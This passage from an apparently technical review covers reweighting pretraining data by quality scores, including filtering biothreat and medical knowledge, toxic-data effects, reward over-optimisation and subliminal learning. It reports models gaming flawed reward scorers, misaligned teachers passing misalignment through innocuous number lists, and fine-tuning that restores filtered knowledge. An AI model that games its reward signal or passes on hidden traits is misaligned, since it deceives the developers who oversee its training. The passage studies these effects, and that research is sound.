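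Suppose the score measures politeness, and the score and two other features each have a standard deviation of 1. The amount of mathematics in a document is uncorrelated with the score (ρ = 0), so its average stays the same at every temperature. Technical difficulty is negatively correlated with the score (ρ = −0.3), perhaps because experts are blunt with each other on forums. The table shows how tilting affects technical difficulty.

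| Technical difficulty | No tilt | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average | 0 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Share of training more than 2 above the original average | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Share more than 3 above | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

At τ = 1 the average falls by less than a third of a standard deviation, but the hardest material loses nearly two-thirds of its share.

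If the variables are not normally distributed, tilting can also change the average of a feature that has zero correlation with the score. The covariance in the formula is calculated under the current tilted distribution, and it can become non-zero as soon as the tilt begins. In the earlier example, the forum and the textbook had the same average score, so source and score were uncorrelated, but the forum's share of training still rose. Only a feature that is statistically independent of the score is safe at every temperature. Developers can easily check any feature they can measure by comparing its weighted average with its unweighted average.

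### A limit on the side effects

There is also a bound for features that nobody has thought to measure. If the weights average 1, the shift in a feature's average is exactly its covariance with the weights in the base distribution. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the weights is √(1/share − 1), where "share" is the effective share of the data. Therefore

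|shift in f| ≤ σ_f √(1/share − 1).

At an effective share of 90%, no feature's average can move by more than a third of its standard deviation. At 50%, the limit is one standard deviation. The bound is nearly exact for mild tilts. With normal scores at τ = 2, it allows a shift of 0.53 standard deviations, and the score itself moves by 0.5. Such a small shift may help explain why Wettig and colleagues saw so little change in perplexity at that temperature. At τ = 0.5, the bound is 7.3 standard deviations, which is too loose to be useful.

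The bound gives rare skills little protection, even when the tilt is mild. If a skill appears in a fraction π of the documents, its standard deviation is √(π(1 − π)). With this value, the bound rules out the skill's complete disappearance only if π is greater than 1 − share. At an effective share of 90%, the weights could therefore still remove any skill found in fewer than a tenth of the documents. For example, a filter could do this by deleting a tenth of the documents, including all those that contain the skill.

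Ordinary quality filters can have a similar effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, describes applying standard web-cleaning rules to the mathematics, code and science pages that the developers had chosen for their corpus. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. The developers instead sorted the pages by subject first, then designed separate filters for each subject.

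A subject's share of the training data is an imperfect guide to how well a model learns it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. An ability can survive on very little text or depend on text that doesn't look relevant, so finding out how tilting affects it requires training models.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

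The strongest test of precise removal is Rathi and Radford's attempt to remove medical knowledge from language models without harming their knowledge of biology. The two subjects are so close that most scores for one will correlate with scores for the other. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. In one version of token filtering, the model could read medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them, which amounts to giving those tokens a weight of zero. In the other version, called removal, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

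The damage was measured as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 100 on medical text means that the filtered model predicts such text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. For the largest models, removing tokens caused a slowdown of over 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because a compute-optimal model trained with so little compute would have about 20 million parameters, fewer than any model in the series, but the gap between the two methods is still very large.

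After instruction tuning, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss on the benchmarks for retained subjects, apart from a slight dip in biology after token filtering. Answers to open-ended medical questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct after token filtering, while answers to general instructions showed no major decline.

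When Rathi and Radford lowered the classifier's threshold to catch more medical tokens, the models' predictions got worse on non-medical text too. Larger models recovered some of this loss because they could learn the retained subjects from less text.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried document filtering on larger models and a more dangerous subject. They wanted an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They compiled a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and flagged the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, while a more lenient one kept those that a classifier labeled harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the compute used.

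Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a higher-quality mix. The first two results columns show accuracy on questions about biological threats, first as multiple choice and then with the model rating each answer separately. The remaining columns show accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) and choosing plausible continuations (HellaSwag).

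| Filter | Threats, multiple choice | Threats, rated separately | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

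Accuracy on the separately rated answers fell to about chance, while general ability hardly changed. LAMBADA scores vary by seven points for no obvious reason, but every filtered model's average on the other three tests is within a point of the unfiltered model's. The strictest filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the classifier recovered some or nearly all of that loss.

The filtered knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models'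 knowledge of threats. Rathi and Radford similarly found that, at their largest scale, a model that had unlearned medicine after pretraining needed only a thirteenth as much medical text to recover as one trained with token removal.

Filtered models still did well on threat questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage.

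Both experiments used hard filters. A graded weight that left a tenth of the medical text in training would probably remove much less knowledge, given how little French text GPT-2 needed. A tilt meant to remove dangerous facts should therefore be strong enough to act like a filter.

### Does a model need bad examples?

Removing toxic text may be different. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues that a model needs to see some toxic text to learn to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. One was steering, which finds the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations the other way as the model writes. The table shows the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models'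 responses to prompts from the ToxiGen dataset.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan made the untreated model more toxic but made every treated model less toxic. The benefit peaked when 4chan text made up 10 to 15% of the training data. With weak steering, the 4chan model lost almost none of its ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering damaged that ability more in the 4chan model than in the clean one.

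The proposed explanation is that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's activations more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan data. Li and colleagues also report that jailbreaks (prompts designed to provoke harmful answers) succeeded less often against the 4chan model with strong steering, 38.5% of the time instead of 46%. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

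To cut 4chan's share of the training data from 10% to 5%, a developer would need to give its posts about 0.47 times the weight of everything else. Models trained with 5% 4chan data had a toxicity score of 33.9 after DPO, roughly midway between the scores for 10% and for none. These results suggest that if down-weighting posts works like removing them, even a mild tilt against toxic text would lose part of the benefit of including it.

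Two other studies support the same conclusion. Maini and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on the safest documents complied with more harmful requests than one trained on raw web text. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a model given extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often after fine-tuning than a model trained on unfiltered data alone. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned actions even more, so this result only weakly supports adding bad examples on purpose.

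Rathi and Radford's experiments, by contrast, removed knowledge from the training data. After refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Classifiers on the filtered models' activations could separate medical tokens from others nearly as well as before, but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. A model that has never learned a subject can apparently refuse all questions about it, but may be unable to refuse questions about one part and answer the rest.

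O'Brien and colleagues suggest reconciling the findings by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a model trained without those documents cannot reproduce it. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests are tendencies that need no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. The team tested models from the Maini study and found that filtering for harm did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

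This distinction is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested both kinds of removal in the same model. It also needs qualifying, because removing discussion of AI did reduce misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' base models, and the clean model in the 4chan study was less toxic than the other model before treatment. Filtering seems to change a base model's tendencies, but the advantage can shrink or reverse after further training, so a developer tilting against a tendency should compare finished models.

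### Losing and repeating data

A strong tilt also makes a model train on some documents many times and others hardly at all. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found earlier that returns from repeating text diminish after about four passes. Suppose the training budget equals the size of the corpus, the developer resamples with replacement, and the scores are normally distributed with σ = 1. Documents that the model is expected to train on more than four times make up 0.6% of training at τ = 2, 19% at τ = 1 and 62% at τ = 0.5.

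The filtering experiments above barely tested this. Tice and colleagues, for example, had 453.5 billion unique tokens left for a 500-billion-token run, so the average document appeared only 1.1 times.

Moderate repetition of good text seems to do little harm. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German language models, compared repeated passes over a carefully filtered set with training on unrepeated random text. Repeating the filtered set worked better, and doubling the number of passes did not hurt benchmark scores. When training on the filtered text increased from 100 to 200 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model gained 2.08 points, more than twice as much as a 350-million-parameter model.

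Fresh text of the same quality is still better than repeated text. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for about ten passes over the top tenth of a corpus scored 0.345 on average over 22 tasks. Doubling the amount of equally good text, which halved the passes to about five, raised the score to 0.356. Adding machine-rewritten documents instead raised it to 0.369. A developer who is short of high-scoring text may therefore do better to add rewritten documents than to lower τ.

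With enough compute, models also benefit from the text that filters discard. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions, training models of several sizes for many passes. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached the lowest loss on three sets of cleaner text when trained on the unfiltered text. A 330-million-parameter model even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, presumably because it could still learn which words occur together.

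The training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with corpus size. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text selected by one common filter after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a web corpus of 240 trillion tokens, overtaking filtered text would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing pretraining runs. Their projection is very uncertain because it extends the trend to a corpus 24,000 times the size of the largest they tested.

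They expect bad text to do lasting harm only where it teaches wrong answers, such as when many documents give Copenhagen as the capital of France. Their experiments measured how well models predict text, not how models behave, so the results show how much a filter reduces capability but not whether an alignment filter is worth that loss.

Reflection's developers used a tilt that avoids most of these losses. They sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers of equal size, discarded the bottom eleven, and sampled the rest with exponentially declining weights. They capped the weights so that no tier appeared more than about twice, and the average was about 1.5 times. With that cap, the effective share of the retained text is at least 75%. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this schedule used compute about 10% more efficiently than uniform sampling from the same tiers, and the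 developers treat differences under 5% as noise. In their tests of uniform sampling, the best number of tiers to keep rose from three at the smallest scale to six at the largest, which agrees with the finding that bigger runs can use worse text.

They also warn that tuning τ on small models can be misleading. A small run uses fewer tokens, so it may never repeat a document that the full run would repeat several times, which makes a strong tilt look better than it should. They solve this by shrinking the corpus in proportion to the training budget, so that the small model sees each source as many times as the large one will.

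## How scorer errors reach the model

A score s is the sum of a document's true quality v and the scorer error e, so its weight splits into two factors:

exp(s/τ) = exp(v/τ) × exp(e/τ).

A document that the scorer overrates by one point gains as much weight as a document that really is one point better. How much this matters depends on how large the biggest errors are and what they correlate with.

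### Random error

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_e. The score's standard deviation is then σ = √(σ_v² + σ_e²), and its correlation with quality is ρ = σ_v/σ. The effect of a tilt on true quality can be derived in three steps.

1. Because the two factors of the weight are independent, the tilt changes quality exactly as it would without the error. Average quality rises by σ_v²/τ.
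2. The error still adds to the KL divergence from the base, which is K = σ²/(2τ²). Rearranging gives σ/τ = √(2K).
3. Since σ_v = ρσ, the gain in step 1 equals ρσ_v × σ/τ, or ρσ_v√(2K).

At a fixed KL divergence K, a perfect scorer would give a gain of σ_v√(2K), and an imperfect scorer gives that gain multiplied by the correlation between its scores and true quality. Gains in the table are in standard deviations of quality.

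| Correlation | Gain at a KL of 0.5 | KL needed for a gain of 1 | Effective share of the data at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8% |

Scorer errors do little harm when the scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the quality the developer wants. At a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs four times the divergence that a perfect scorer would require for the same improvement, and has hardly any effective data left.

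The average score doesn't reflect this loss. Tilting raises the average score by σ²/τ, but true quality accounts for only a fraction ρ² of that rise. If the correlation ρ between score and true quality is 0.5, a developer who reports the rise in the average score as the improvement in quality overstates the improvement fourfold.

Averaging several scorers reduces random error. If k scorers have independent errors, each with variance σ_e², the error of their average has variance σ_e²/k. If each scorer's correlation with the true value is 0.5, averaging three scorers raises it to 0.71 and averaging twelve raises it to 0.89. But if the errors of each pair of scorers correlate at 0.5, the average can't exceed a correlation of 0.63, however many scorers are used. Scorers that learned from the same judge probably share many of its mistakes.

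Some documents, such as short ones, may also have noisier scores. The developer can multiply each score's distance from the average by ρ² for that kind of document. This gives the expected quality under the normal model and keeps noisy scores from producing most of the extreme weights.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The normaliser Z contains the average of exp(e/τ), and heavy tails make that average infinite. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for large x. The density is then 3/x⁴, and the average includes the integral of

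exp(x/τ) × 3/x⁴.

An exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, so this expression increases without limit and the integral diverges at every temperature. If the tail is exactly exponential, with probability exp(−x/b), Z is finite only when τ is greater than b.

Z is finite for any real corpus, but a few scorer errors can still dominate training. In a corpus of a million documents whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the largest error is typically about 4.8 if the errors are normal. At τ = 2, that multiplies the document's weight by 11. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common example of a heavy-tailed distribution, the largest is typically about 60 and multiplies the weight by roughly 10 trillion. That document would usually account for over 99% of the total training weight, whatever its true quality.

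Limiting the KL divergence does not solve the problem, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for all x above 1. Moving a thousandth of the probability to scores above 1,000 raises the average score by about 1.5 and produces a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Moving a millionth of it to scores above a million raises the average by the same amount but produces a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. If those high scores come from scorer errors, true quality has not improved.

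A strict filter fails in the same way. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, the average quality of examples scoring above a threshold falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. If both tails are light, error and quality are independent, and quality has no upper limit, then tilting harder improves quality indefinitely.

Current reward models seem to have light tails, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues had one model score 16,000 responses from a chatbot, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A chatbot that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have moved over 13 nats from its starting point and gained almost no average reward. They tested only two reward models and measured scores, not errors. A developer can check a scorer by plotting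 the logarithm of the share of documents scoring above x against x. If the curve keeps bending downwards, the tail is light, and if it flattens out, the tail is heavy.

Clipping the weights avoids the worst case, as does using a score with an upper limit, such as the log-probability that a document is good. Kwa and colleagues warn that limits do harm when the true values are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a very large loss than for a loss at the clipping limit.

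### When a stronger tilt lowers quality

With independent normal errors, a stronger tilt always raises true quality, even if the gain is small. In experiments with reward models, however, optimising too strongly can lower quality, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

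For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The term αd matches the correlation rule, in which the gain is also proportional to √K. The other term is a loss that independent normal error would not cause. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model.

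Heavy tails are an unlikely explanation if reward models have light ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a simple case for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more variable scores, accuracy improves at first. Once n is large enough, the top score usually belongs to a wrong answer. With normal scores, the turning point is around

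n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those for wrong ones.

A similar calculation works for an exponential tilt. If good documents have scores with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g, their average weight is exp(μ_g/τ + σ_g²/(2τ²)), and the same formula with μ_b and σ_b applies to bad ones. Dividing the first by the second shows that the tilt multiplies the odds of drawing a good document by

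exp((μ_g − μ_b)/τ − (σ_b² − σ_g²)/(2τ²)).

The odds of good to bad documents are highest at τ = (σ_b² − σ_g²)/(μ_g − μ_b) and return to their original value at half that temperature. Suppose half of a corpus is good, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the bad half has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| τ | No tilt | 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
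| Good documents' share of training | 50% | 59% | 60% | 50% | 38% | 0.2% |

The average score rises at every step, so tracking it would not reveal the problem. Spam written to look informative could plausibly have scores like these, since the scorer would mistake some of it for informative text and score some of it correctly.

### How strong a tilt the labels can support

A scorer trained on more comparisons should tolerate a stronger tilt. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much stronger. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They collected 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and weighted them by exp(s/τ). Because they reweighted a fixed set of responses, their experiment is closer to a data tilt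 than reinforcement learning is.

The highest gold reward across all tilt strengths grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since √log M rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M.

Their theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, says that the gain cannot exceed

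σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is here the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the limit is the gain from a perfect scorer. Otherwise the labels set the limit, and a stronger tilt can only add errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL budget grow with log(pM), which means that ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

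### Weights that grow more slowly

Another response to large errors is to replace the exponential. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a reward model heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the order of the responses but stretches the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and scored it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the scores rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty, which punishes large increases in probability more heavily, they typically rose and levelled off.

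Rényi divergence has an adjustable order. At order 2, it equals minus the logarithm of the effective share of the data, so limiting it is the same as setting a minimum effective sample size. The paper derives the best weights under such a limit, which at order 2 are

w = max(s − t, 0),

with the threshold t chosen to meet the limit. Documents below the threshold get no weight, and above it the weight grows in a straight line.

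When scores are normally distributed and the effective share is 37%, these weights raise the average score by 1.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.00 for the exponential. They also limit the influence of outliers. In the heavy-tailed example, with t near the average score, the document overrated by 60 would supply about 0.01% of the training instead of nearly all of it. But they remove low-scoring documents completely, as a hard filter does.

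Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the scorer. The heavy tails in this experiment were artificial, and the paper notes that widely used reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the tail for each prompt and uses that to set how strongly to favour high scores.

### Systematic error

A scorer may consistently overrate one kind of document. If it adds b points to the score of every document about schools, the tilt multiplies their weight relative to the rest by exp(b/τ), regardless of their quality. For b = 1, that is a factor of 1.6 at τ = 2, 2.7 at τ = 1 and 7.4 at τ = 0.5. A larger corpus doesn't reduce this error, because the scorer overrates the new documents about schools too.

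For example, QuRater gives high educational ratings to text that is merely about schools. Wettig and colleagues also measured which topics and people its ratings favour. They used QuRater to rate AboutMe, a set of 10 million web pages on which people and organisations describe themselves, and sampled 10% of the pages at τ = 2. A neutral score would keep 10% of every group. The table gives some of the highest and lowest retention rates.

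| Criterion | Topics kept most | Topics kept least | Roles kept most | Roles kept least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | Research and universities 16%, schools 15% | Fashion and women 6%, online stores 7% | Classroom teacher 17% | Band 6%, drummer 7% |
| Required expertise | Research and universities 18%, law 15% | Fashion and women 7%, online stores 7% | Postdoctoral fellow 22% | Quilter 6%, "mommy" 6% |
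| Facts and trivia | Research and universities 16%, energy and water 13% | Fashion and women 7%, hair and beauty 7% | Geologist 17% | Manicurist 6%, "mummy" 6% |
| Writing style | Art galleries 14%, books 14% | Cars 7%, online stores 7% | Travel writer 16% | Hacker 8%, YouTuber 8% |

The share of pages kept varied less by region. The largest gap came from selection by writing style, which kept 12% of pages from Southern and Western Europe and 8% from Eastern Asia. These rates are slightly more balanced than those of earlier selection methods tested on the same pages.

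Not all of this is scorer error, since a quilter's page probably does demand less expertise than a postdoctoral fellow's. But the ratings for facts and expertise suppressed pages by people in several roles that women traditionally hold, and a developer who wanted expert text may not have wanted to remove pages by and about women. Wettig and colleagues note that researchers know little about how such imbalances affect the trained model.

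These rates come from a mild tilt, which kept postdoctoral fellows' pages 3.7 times as often as quilters' pages. If ratings vary about equally within the two groups, an exact tilt at τ = 1 would square that ratio, to about 13. Wettig and colleagues report that top-k selection made the imbalances far worse.

In reinforcement learning, a model can produce more and more of whatever the scorer overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. A data tilt is less vulnerable to this kind of error because it can only upweight apologies already in the corpus.

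If the developer knows about a bias, the simplest remedy is to keep each group's share of the training data fixed and tilt only within groups. Subtracting each group's average score has a similar effect. Both methods also erase real differences in quality between groups, so they suit features that should not matter, such as the language of a text. Correcting one bias may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for the well-known length bias in reward models did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

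Editing documents can reveal unknown biases in the scorer. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tests reward models on masked and shuffled inputs. A developer could likewise shuffle the steps of a tutorial, which should lower its educational rating, or change the name of a school, which should not lower the rating.

### Harmful documents that the scorer misses

Suppose 1% of a corpus is harmful and the scorer rates a tenth of the harmful documents as harmless. Those documents keep the same weight as ordinary text. If the tilt multiplies the weight of the harmful documents that the scorer catches by w, harmful text makes up

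0.01(0.1 + 0.9w) / (0.99 + 0.01(0.1 + 0.9w))

of the training. This is 0.19% for w = 0.1, 0.11% for w = 0.01 and 0.10% for w = 0. No temperature can lower it further. A trillion-token corpus would still contain about a billion harmful tokens. Once w is well below the miss rate, a stronger tilt achieves almost nothing, and the developer should work on the scorer instead.

Rathi and Radford tested how much such mistakes matter when removing medical knowledge. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped a growing fraction of its labels at random, in both directions, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate to about 15%. A small increase in errors made filtering significantly less effective, and further increases made less and less difference.

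A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. Suppose it cuts the miss rate in the example above from 10% to 1%. Harmful text would then make up 0.014% of what a hard filter keeps, instead of 0.10%, but the filter might discard 30% of the harmless text instead of 2%. Larger models can make up for some of that loss, as they did in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

Improving a classifier does not always require better labels. Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier, used it to label new text, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small one on tokens, but consistently less accurate on whole documents.

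They also suggest that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through. Their own models were too small to test this.

Gradient masking is designed to tolerate unwanted text that was not labelled. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Shilov and colleagues pursued in 2025, the developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject. When a text is labelled as unwanted, a mask blocks its gradient from the rest of the network, so only the reserved part learns from it, and the developer deletes that part after training. Unlabelled text on the subject should also mostly affect the reserved part, because that part already predicts such text well and leaves the rest of the network little to learn. Rathi and Radford write that the model could in principle build on weak labels and learn to separate the data itself.

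If this works, the documents the scorer misses no longer set a minimum on how much of the unwanted subject the final model retains. But the complete network still learns that subject, so the developer has to keep the network secure until the deletion.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares four general remedies.

| Remedy | Random error | Heavy-tailed error | Systematic error | Missed items |
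|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several scorers | Helps if errors are independent | Helps if outliers differ | Helps only if biases differ | Helps if any scorer can flag a document |
| Gentler tilt | Saves data but gives up quality | Helps, but may not be enough | Reduces the distortion | No help |
| Trusted calibration set | Shows how far to trust the score | May contain no outliers | Helps if it covers the affected groups | Needs thousands of labels |
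| Audit of top-weighted documents | Measures true quality | Finds outliers quickly | Shows what the scorer overrates | Finds few of them |

The best way to combine several scorers depends on the kind of error they make. Averaging suits random error. In the heavy-tailed example, however, one scorer's error of 60 would still add 15 points to the average of four scores, whereas taking the lowest score would usually remove it. For harmful text, two scorers that each miss 10% independently would together miss 1% if either could flag a document, but they would also raise more false alarms. *Whether or Where?* reviews earlier experiments in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation in some settings.

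A small trusted set can be used to set each scorer's weight. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, put a weighted sum of scores in the exponent and choose the coefficients that give the best results on 200 examples with known answers. They tested this on science questions with artificial scorers of varying accuracy. Scorers that were worse than chance received negative coefficients, so a high score from them counted against an answer. On school mathematics, a calibrated combination of four language models beat selection by individual reward models and kept improving as the number of candidate answers grew. They stress the importance of correlation between the scorers' errors.

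The same approach can set the temperature of a data tilt. The developer labels a sample for true quality, computes the weighted average quality at several temperatures, and stops lowering τ when that average stops rising. In the earlier example, this would find the peak before any training. For strong tilts, however, a random sample is too small. With normally distributed scores and τ = 0.5, 200 labelled documents give an effective sample size below four. Labelling documents drawn in proportion to their weights works better and also serves as the audit.

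The easiest protection against heavy tails is to read the ten documents with the largest weights, which would expose a very large scoring error. The developer can then add any mistakes it finds to the scorer's training data. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

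Finding harmful documents that the scorer missed requires a separate check of those it rated harmless. If 0.1% of these are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten. Reviewers also find only problems they can recognise, so they would miss traits with no visible sign in the text.

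## Traits the scorer cannot see in the text

Better training may teach a scorer to catch the harmful documents it misses. But some datasets give a model a trait that nobody intended, even though each document looks harmless. If the score is statistically independent of whatever carries the trait, tilting doesn't change the trait's average strength in the data at any temperature.

### Subliminal learning

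Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard design:

1. The researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer containing something other than numbers in the requested format.
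3. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Computer code and worked mathematics also transmitted traits. A teacher that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned passed on its misalignment through number lists, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

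Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the initial weights that teacher and student share. They proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*). A simplified version, with squared error as the loss, can be proved in three steps.

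1. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small vector d. On an input x, its output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters.
2. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJd.
3. The dot product of this direction with d is ‖Jd‖², which is never negative.

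The result holds for any x, so a list of numbers can move the student towards an owl-loving teacher. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides d, and the argument no longer works.

The theorem does not directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that training gives the student a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The vector's effect on number lists is largely specific to one model, which helps explain why students from other model families usually learn little.

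### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences many times. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity to the original, and they kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. For sentences unrelated to animals, they also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the trait. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

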